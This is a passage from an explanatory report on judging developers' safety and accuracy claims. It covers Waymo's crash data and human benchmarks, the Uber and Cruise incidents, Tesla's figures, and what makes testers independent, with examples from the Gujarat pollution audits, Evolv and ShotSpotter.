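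Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when it had driven very few driverless miles from which to judge safety. Over its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a human driver to report to the police. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four such collisions per million miles. A car as safe as a human driver would still have two or fewer in a million miles about 24% of the time, so the result was encouraging but only weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

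### What Waymo's crash figures show

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had better evidence because they had more miles to study. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, covered 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023. They found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes, but human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck.

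Waymo's staff extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in a second peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

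By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
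| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of the crashes with an injury were rear-end collisions between vehicles, and the reduction for these was only 48%. Waymo has less control over a driver who hits its car from behind than over how its own car behaves at an intersection.

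The figures cover surface streets in warm cities, so they provide little evidence of how the cars perform in snow or on motorways. Analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are too rare to compare separately at this mileage.

### How the choice of human benchmark changes the result

Waymo has to report even light contact, while human drivers often leave a minor crash without reporting it. To make the comparison fairer, Waymo focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which are harder to overlook. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police records do not count such vehicles either.

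A fair comparison with human drivers also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Dividing Waymo's crashed cars by its miles and comparing the result with the national crash rate makes Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice as high, relative to human drivers, as it is.

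The correction for unreported crashes is more debatable. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded human crash rate by 1 − 0.32, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74%. Waymo does not apply the correction to crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury.

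Location makes the largest difference. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, used simpler crash rates for human drivers across whole urban areas and did not correct for unreported crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives those rates, which can be used in place of Waymo's benchmark.

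| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human rate, Waymo's benchmark | Human rate, Teoh and colleagues | Reduction with Waymo's benchmark | Reduction with the lower human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 71% | 59% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.28 | 90% | 48% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.75 | 65% | 51% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.44 | 84% | 64% |

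In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the gap between the two human rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is five times the other rate, and the correction explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense areas where it carries most passengers.

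Waymo's approach is more sensible for a taxi service, but it greatly affects the headline figure. San Francisco accounts for less than a third of the miles but more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. With the lower human rates, the reduction in injury crashes across these four cities would be about 54%. That comparison is harsh on Waymo because it counts every injury anyone alleged after a Waymo crash, but only the human crashes that were reported to the police.

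Empty cars also lower the injury figures. A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside who could be injured, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports on driverless cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

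If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, its reduction would fall from 82% to roughly 72%. Also using the lower human rates would leave a reduction of a little over a quarter. This rough calculation uses the assumption least favourable to Waymo at each step, and Jang's sample also includes other companies' cars. Exposing fewer people to injury is also a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel it out. Airbag deployments, which depend much less on whether anyone was in the Waymo, showed the same 82% reduction.

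### What other researchers found

Insurance claims data doesn't depend on crashes being reported to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers from the same areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety equipment, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

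The study was based on nine property claims and two injury claims. About 26 injury claims were expected, but with so few observed, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%. Liability claims are also a narrower measure than crashes, because they depend on who was to blame and whether the other side pursued the matter. A company whose cars film everything can more easily contest a weak claim.

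Swiss Re's participation did not make the study an independent check, because Waymo published it and four of its six listed authors had also written Waymo's own crash comparison. The study is still useful because it adds a second kind of data that supports the same conclusion.

The IIHS study comes closer to that. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, crashes on private property and crashes with a human driving, they had 736 incidents involving several companies' cars. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. Two of the three researchers had to agree. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the incidents.

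Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. Waymo also had three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether it did better or worse than people.

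Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo for the most important number, its mileage. Two of them had also joined Waymo staff in writing a checklist for such studies, and Waymo's website lists the IIHS among its "Safety Research Partners". These ties are much weaker than Swiss Re's, and the insurers who pay for the institute lose money if they underestimate crashes. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the company would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold or conceal about 140 crashes that people would normally report to hide it. Either would be very hard to keep secret in cities full of cameras, passengers and police.

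Jang compared the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. When one human driver rear-ends another, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers do each equally often. In fairly serious crashes, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

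This good ratio doesn't seem to come from driverless cars braking abruptly and causing others to hit them. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven ones. The interval just includes no difference, so the advantage is uncertain, but a large increase is very unlikely. Jang's comparison, which doesn't rely on Waymo's count of its own miles, shows that driverless cars' crashes follow the pattern one would expect if they seldom run into things, but it can't show that they crash less often overall.

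### What the federal crash reports leave out

All of these crash comparisons used reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Other researchers can download the same reports and check them against Waymo's list of the ones it counted, so they can dispute its classifications one by one. Few developers of facial recognition or predictive policing software have given outsiders such useful data.

However, the reports do not include the number of miles driven. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that publishes that number. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars but could not say whether that was many or few for the distance driven.

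When a regulator collected mileage, researchers could check developers' safety claims. In April 2023 Cruise announced that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates within San Francisco, using miles that companies had reported to California's public utilities commission. It found that Cruise's crash rate was well above that of human drivers and that Waymo's was below it.

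Human drivers fail to report many small bumps, which could make Cruise look worse by comparison. But Waymo also had to report small bumps, and it did far better than Cruise. Although the comparison covered only about three-quarters of a million Cruise miles, a public agency's mileage records had given researchers reason to doubt a developer's favourable claim.

Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were redacted, some of them completely. Jang found that, among crashes where a separate field named a police agency, 46% were classed as not worth reporting and had descriptions that didn't mention the police. Jang used a language model to read the descriptions, and its output tended to follow the company's version of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck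 the other party, but the model's output matched this in only seven.

Even the simple fields in crash data can mislead. Waymo records a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote operator. A researcher who selects crashes with no operator therefore gets 455 from Waymo and only one from any other company, and may mistake a result about Waymo for one about the whole industry. Towing is also a poor sign of severity. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, largely because companies collect any car that cannot resume driving itself.

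In June 2025 NHTSA raised the amount of damage a crash must cause before companies have to report it. According to Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here’s Why That Matters*, the revised rules let companies ask the agency to withhold the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Safety campaigners feared losing early warnings from small incidents. Teoh and colleagues welcomed the higher threshold because they had found 78% of the incidents they read too trivial to include. They are right about comparing crash rates, but a run of scraped kerbs after a software update might reveal a fault before anybody gets hurt, and that pattern is much harder to see without the software version.

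### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software predicted her path again without using her earlier movements. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

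Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms had been causing needless braking. Setting a threshold in facial recognition involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses, but a miss by the car's software could kill someone. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

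The operator, the remaining safeguard, had been looking at a phone. The board named this distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its operators, and Arizona for weak oversight. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Its testing division had no safety manager. It also had no formal safety plan, which an outside reviewer would have discovered by asking for one. A track test with a dummy crossing away from a junction would probably have exposed the fault.

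Cruise's failure, by contrast, concerned what the company disclosed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's motor vehicle department said it saw only video of the first impact and learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play it, but that a bad internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

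California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The company later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the state's utilities commission. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums were tiny compared with the billions of dollars its parent company, General Motors, had spent on it. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

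The case also weakens confidence in the federal crash data as a whole. Each crash report comes from the company with the most to lose, and in this case the company left out the worst thing its car had done. Investigators eventually learned the truth because the crash was serious, happened in public and drew the attention of several agencies. They would be less likely to catch a similar omission about a minor injury.

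### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year. At least five of these happened after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem.

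Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles that December. Its safety chief cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that its cars should behave better around buses. The district reported further violations after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

None of the Austin incidents injured a child, so they did not appear in Waymo's crash statistics. The company could truthfully report 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers while its cars kept breaking a rule that protects children. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and the district's count alone does not show who does it more often. But Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so the whole fleet can repeat a fault until somebody fixes it, whereas human drivers make the mistake separately.

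The evidence came from bus cameras that belonged to neither Waymo nor a car regulator, so it was far more useful than another company summary would have been. It also showed that the repair had failed, because the district could keep counting incidents after Waymo announced the update.

Also in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Investigators can check the car's speeds against its recorded data, but the 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model of a human driver. In that model, the driver approaches at the same speed as the car did, although a careful person might have slowed down earlier on seeing children near a school.

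### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes crash figures for its driver assistance software, which steers and controls the car's speed while a human driver supervises. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles for its cars without Autopilot. It gave the American average as one per 702,000 miles.

Comparing Autopilot's crash rate with the average driver's is unfair. People use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, whereas the average covers all roads. Teslas are also newer than most cars. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot accounts for the cars' age but not the type of road. Even a fair comparison would measure the software together with the human watching the road, so it could not show how the software would drive alone.

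Critics cannot settle the question with federal crash counts either. From July 2021 to November 2023, companies reported more than 2,400 crashes involving driver assistance, and Tesla reported most of them, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). But Tesla has far more cars with driver assistance on the road than its competitors, and its cars automatically send it crash data, so it learns of crashes that another manufacturer might never hear about.

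Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee on board, are more directly comparable with Waymo's cars. But during the service's first months, Tesla had the descriptions of their crashes withheld from the federal files as confidential. It has also not published mileage by city and month, or said how many miles the cars drove unsupervised. Outsiders can count the crashes, but they cannot calculate a meaningful crash rate, judge what the cars did wrong, or tell whether the service is safer or much more dangerous than Waymo's.

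### When a developer's figures deserve trust

Waymo's safety figures have held up better than Cruise's, although Waymo has as strong a commercial interest in good results as Cruise had. Waymo published its mileage, used crash categories defined by others, and identified the reports behind each total. This let IIHS researchers apply a different definition of a crash and a different human benchmark, and they still found a large reduction in crashes. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers on the city streets they serve.

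That conclusion may not hold in a new city, on a new kind of road or after a major software change, and it does not apply to another company. A regulator considering any of these cases should ask for the miles driven, the individual crash reports and the software versions, and should treat a percentage published without them as a marketing claim. It should also ask for evidence on particular dangers, such as stopped school buses, because a fleet can drive millions of safe miles and still handle one situation badly every time.

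## Does it matter who runs the test, and what makes a tester independent?

Who runs a test can change the result a great deal. But a developer's test and an outsider's usually also differ in design, so a gap between their figures does not by itself show that the developer was biased. The best evidence that the tester's incentives matter comes from India, where false reports of factories' pollution fell by about 80% after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors measuring it.

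Differences in test conditions can be mistaken for bias. Essex Police commissioned two studies whose detection rates differed by 38 percentage points, probably because of the cameras, sites and photographs. Neither tester made or sold the software. If its developer, Corsight, had published the higher figure, critics would probably have blamed the whole gap on bias.

Comparing only tests of similar design does not fully solve this problem, since a tester's stake in the result can affect the design. If a company tests on easy photographs because they make its product look accurate, an outsider who uses the same photographs will get the same result, and it will look as if the company's stake made no difference. To isolate the effect of the stake, somebody has to keep the product and the measurements the same and change only the testers' incentives, preferably by assigning them at random.

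### How a stake can shape a result without fraud

Anyone who runs a test makes choices on which honest people disagree, and a tester with a stake in the result may favour the flattering option each time. Clearview's panel searched for politicians, who are easy to find online. PredPol's founders and their co-authors reported a fall in crime relative to no patrols at all. Amazon answered the ACLU with results at a strict matching threshold but did not report how many true matches the system missed at that threshold. Each choice had some justification and did not involve inventing data.

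Measuring many outcomes can also make a weak product look effective. Suppose a company measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a product that does nothing, and calls a result significant if chance would produce one at least that favourable only 2.5% of the time. The probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the company reports only that result, readers cannot tell that it was luck.

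Selective publication works in a similar way. The National Physical Laboratory reported Corsight's detection rate for all five filming days. The rate varied by nine percentage points, so a supplier or campaigner could quote a true figure from whichever day suited their case.

Developers may also check bad results more carefully than good ones. An engineer who sees a surprisingly low score looks for a mistake in the test, often finds one, and corrects it. The engineer checks a surprisingly high score less carefully, so mistakes that helped the product remain. Even if the engineer is sincere and every correction is right, the final score is too high on average.

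### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Most of them choose and pay a certified private firm to do it. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

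Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to a reformed scheme for two years. Each of these factories had to use an auditor the researchers chose at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

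In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of the trial the colleges also made surprise visits to factories still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with real pollution levels in both groups.

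Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges did not find this pattern in their own readings, so it cannot be explained by factories cleaning their smoke only as much as the law required.

| Measure | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed scheme |
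|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Auditors working under it still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

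Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory in the reformed scheme than at one outside it. The result therefore cannot be due to more honest firms joining the scheme. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with the colleges' readings, the difference was in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12).

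About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed scheme also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cut their water pollution. Limiting the influence of a few extreme readings in the comparison group reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above them. In the year before the trial, it had penalised about one factory in ten by having its electricity or water cut off at least once.

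The trial cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the scheme got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. The parts also depend on each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins business even when somebody checks the readings. If nobody checks, a factory can bribe the auditor it is assigned. And an auditor whose fee does not cover the measurements has a reason to skip them in either case.

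The Gujarat result may not apply directly to facial recognition. Dozens of audit firms there competed on price, and some evidently made up readings. Nothing suggests that the National Physical Laboratory has made up results, and its reputation is worth more to it than one police contract. But if a law required every supplier to buy a certificate and let suppliers choose among many testing firms, the market would look much more like Gujarat's.

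A second laboratory can rerun facial recognition software on the same video, and a second team can recount the crashes of a company's self-driving vehicles. Repeat checks would work less well for crime forecasts, because crime records are incomplete.

### Why developers' studies find larger effects

In other fields, researchers have mostly had to compare published studies, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared such studies of education programmes in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*. According to a summary by SREE (2020), an American society of education researchers, studies that the developer ran or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as those found by independent studies of the same programme. Because the programme was the same, the gap can't be explained simply by developers with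 better products commissioning more studies. However, developers may have left some of their bad results unpublished.

In medicine, too, studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, according to a Cochrane systematic review of research on drugs and medical devices (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, 2017). If half of the other studies were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be. Differences in trial quality, as measured by standard checks such as whether patients were properly assigned at random, did not explain the gap. A regulator who checks only whether a test followed good procedure could therefore miss a bias in what the test compared or what the company published.

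Criminologists have argued for three decades about whether it matters who runs the test. In *To develop and test* (2006), Lawrence Sherman reviews the evidence and accepts that evaluators who helped to develop a programme report better results. In Lösel and Schmucker's review of treatment for sex offenders, an evaluator's involvement in the programme almost doubled its measured effect. A later review of 300 randomized trials of programmes to reduce offending found the largest effects where the evaluators had the most influence. It also looked at 12 earlier reviews of the question, 11 of which had found the same pattern.

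In 1995 the criminologist Mark Lipsey offered two explanations for why programmes appear to work better when their developers are involved in evaluating them. The "cynical" one is that evaluators with a stake in the programme present its results too favourably. The other is that developers make sure staff deliver the programme properly, so it really does work better. *Effectiveness of school-based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* (2021) found larger reductions in bullying when the developer took part in the evaluation, and concluded that either explanation was possible.

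Sherman favours the second. Lösel and Schmucker found that programmes whose evaluators were involved in them had also followed their plans more closely, although the evaluators may have supplied that information themselves. Sherman knows of no proven case of faked data in crime prevention research. Eight of his own 15 field experiments found no effect on crime. He also cites David Olds, who designed a programme of home visits by nurses to high-risk mothers, ran three trials of it in different places, and found consistent benefits.

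This is a good reply to anybody who thinks that developers are generally dishonest, but it does not show that their figures are unbiased, since a stake in the result can affect it without dishonesty. It also applies better to academics than to companies. Sherman points out that criminologists whose programme fails can try another and usually lose no money. A company with one product and a sales target has no alternative to try and could lose money if the product fails.

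The pattern is not universal. In a review of 42 evaluations of police strategies, such as patrols at crime hot spots, greater involvement by the evaluator was not associated with larger effects. Of these reviews, it is the closest to predictive policing, though the evaluators were mostly researchers with nothing to sell. According to *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program*, Eisner and Humphreys found larger effects in studies of family programmes where a conflict of interest was likely, but the difference was not statistically significant.

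Outsiders can be biased too. A journalist gets more attention for exposing a failure than for confirming a success, and an academic may dislike a popular programme. *A commentary on evidenced-based parenting programs* defends Triple P, a parenting programme from the University of Queensland. It argues that developers' research is not necessarily more biased than work by outsiders with strong theoretical preferences, and reports that 43% of 140 studies of Triple P's results had no author from the university. That is a substantial body of outside work, but more than half of the studies did have a university author.

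In at least one case, outside evaluators reported better results than insiders. Researchers who had helped to run four Australian trials of meetings between offenders and victims found no average effect on reconvictions, while outside evaluators found a reduction across eight British and American trials. The places and the offenders differed, so this does not prove a bias against finding success. The British evaluators had also added their most favourable analysis after the people running the trials suggested it, which shows how hard it can be to say who is independent.

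Regulators have reason to discount a developer's figure whichever explanation is right. Either the developer's choices inflated the result, or its staff made the programme work better, in which case the benefit was real but the public will get it only if those staff stay. For example, if a supplier's engineers adjust the cameras every morning of a facial recognition trial, the results may be accurate, but a police force can learn little from them about how the system will perform after the engineers leave.

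Reviews of programmes to reduce school exclusions fit this reasoning. *School-based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion* found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations in studies run under tightly controlled, favourable conditions, and 0.13 in evaluations under more ordinary ones. The 2025 update, *School-Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion*, found an average effect of 0.055 in studies by independent evaluators, too small to distinguish from zero.

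### Independent in name: Evolv and ShotSpotter

Evolv sells scanners meant to detect weapons as people walk through without emptying their pockets. A sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested the scanner in 2021 and published a favourable report. IPVM, a surveillance-industry trade publication, obtained a fuller private version. The BBC reported in 2022 that, according to this version, the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. IPVM reported that Evolv had helped edit the public version.

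With only 24 walk-throughs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. Even 25% would matter to a school buying the scanner to keep knives out. Evolv argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers. That is a reasonable argument for giving buyers the figures in confidence, but not for letting them rely on a report that omits the figures.

Evolv also claimed that a British government agency had tested its technology. The agency told the BBC that it did not do that kind of testing. In 2024 Evolv changed the claim to say that an independent company had tested the scanner against the agency's standards, but that company objected to the suggestion that it had validated the system. Testing a product against a specification is much narrower than judging whether it works in a school.

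The FTC alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had made false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The agency said a scanner at one school had failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. Staff later raised the scanner's sensitivity, and half of its alarms were false. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order forbids unsupported claims and required the company to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said that the case was about its past marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology.

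ShotSpotter is a less clear-cut case. The company, now called SoundThinking, places microphones around cities to detect gunfire and alert the police. It advertised 97% accuracy and hired the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics to review the figure, which Edgeworth confirmed in 2021. That August, Chicago's inspector general, a city watchdog, reported on 50,176 alerts from a 17-month period. Police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9%. Excluding alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 11%.

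These figures measure different things. The 97% is based on errors that police departments reported to the company, so any alert they didn't report as an error counted as correct. Suppose officers respond to 1,000 alerts, find evidence of a shooting at 90, find nothing at 910, and report 30 errors. The company could claim 97% accuracy and a critic 9%, but neither would know how many of the other 880 alerts were gunshots.

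ShotSpotter replied that officers often find no evidence even when a shooting was real, and that the inspector general had not measured the system's accuracy. Both points are fair. A shooter can leave before the police arrive, and a revolver does not eject its cartridge cases when fired. But the same uncertainty undermines the 97% figure, because officers who find nothing usually cannot tell whether the alert was wrong, and so have little reason to report an error.

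Edgeworth's calculations may have been correct, but the question and the data were weak. A tester who controlled the design could have fired guns at known times and places, set off fireworks at others, and counted the alerts. The inspector general also examined how the alerts affected policing, which the company's accuracy figure could not cover. Some officers had treated frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there.

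### What makes a tester independent

The first condition is that the company under test does not choose the tester. Gujarat's auditors could lose current and future customers by reporting honestly, even if nobody asked them to lie. A regulator can prevent this by assigning testers from a qualified list, at random or by rotation. Where only one or two laboratories are competent, the regulator can appoint one itself.

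A tester's payment must not depend on the result. The company can still pay, for instance through a fee to a central fund, as long as it cannot negotiate the amount or withhold it. The fee must also cover the work. The reformed scheme in Gujarat paid auditors nearly twice what factories had been paying. A regulator that always takes the cheapest bid may underpay testers as the factories did, but with public money.

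The tester must also control the design, including the data, the comparison, the threshold and the outcomes measured. The developer should still be able to comment, because it may know that a camera angle or a setting would make the test unfair. The tester should invite such objections before the test and publish them with its answers, because a developer who first objects to the threshold after seeing the score is much harder to believe.

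Testers need the right to publish without the company's permission. Security or privacy can justify removing some details, but someone other than the company should decide which ones, and the report should state that the tester removed them. Publication should also have a deadline, so that findings do not stay unpublished for months, as those on the Police National Database did.

Finally, somebody without a stake in the rollout must be able to stop or delay it. It is probably better if this is not the tester, because a laboratory that could ban products would face heavy pressure over every measurement. If nobody has that power, an honest report may change nothing. Factories in Gujarat had a reason to clean up because the regulator could cut off their electricity.

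Few tests meet all of these conditions.

| Test | Who chose the tester | Who paid | Who controlled publication | Who could stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth's review of ShotSpotter | The company | The company | The company | Each city |
| National Physical Laboratory's test for the Police National Database | Home Office and police | Home Office and police | Home Office | Home Office and police |
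| NIST's facial recognition tests | Developers choose whether to enter | US government | NIST | Not NIST |
| Chicago inspector general's review | The inspector general | City | The inspector general | City government |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Auditors reported to the regulator | Regulator |

A tester who meets every condition for independence can still be careless or prejudiced. Gujarat's scheme guarded against this by having other people repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. The same check would work whether the tester was hostile or friendly to the developer, if a second laboratory reran part of each test and the regulator published any large disagreement.

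### Public bodies with a stake

A public body can lack independence even if it makes no profit. A police force that has asked for money to buy a system, announced it and trained its officers will find it embarrassing to report that the system does not work. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* reviews programmes in which police study a recurring problem and design a response to it. The average effect was 0.362 standard deviations in projects submitted for policing awards, compared with 0.101 in scholarly publications. People naturally enter their successes for awards, so the difference does not suggest that anyone falsified results. But a regulator that relied on case studies chosen by police forces would see a similarly favourable selection.

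Agencies can also have a stake in making a new method fail. In 2003 the Illinois legislature told the state police to test a type of identity parade developed by the psychologist Gary Wells. Witnesses see people one at a time, and the officer in charge does not know who the suspect is. This method had produced fewer mistakes in laboratory experiments than showing everyone at once, but the state police reported in 2006 that it produced more in real cases.

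Sherman identifies serious flaws in the test. A lawyer for the Chicago police led it, and, contrary to the report, it did not assign cases at random. In Chicago and Joliet the method depended on the area, and in Evanston on whether the case number was odd or even. Officers using the old method knew who the suspect was, so they could steer a witness away from the innocent people in the lineup, which would make the old method look more accurate. A fair test would have compared all four combinations of showing people together or one at a time, with or without an officer who knew which person was the suspect.

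Sherman argues that Wells should have helped to run the experiment, and Wells's expertise would certainly have improved it. But Wells had a stake in the result, and so did the police, whom the legislature put in charge after excluding him. DNA evidence had recently shown that some people on the state's death row were innocent, and the old parades were among the methods under suspicion. The legislature would have done better to appoint a tester with no stake in either method and let both Wells and the police criticise the design beforehand.

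A tester inside government can be independent if it does not answer to the agency that wants the system. Chicago's inspector general belonged to the same city government that paid for ShotSpotter, but did not work for the police and could publish critical findings. The office could not end the contract, though, and the city kept the microphones on for another three years.

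## What access does an outside tester need?

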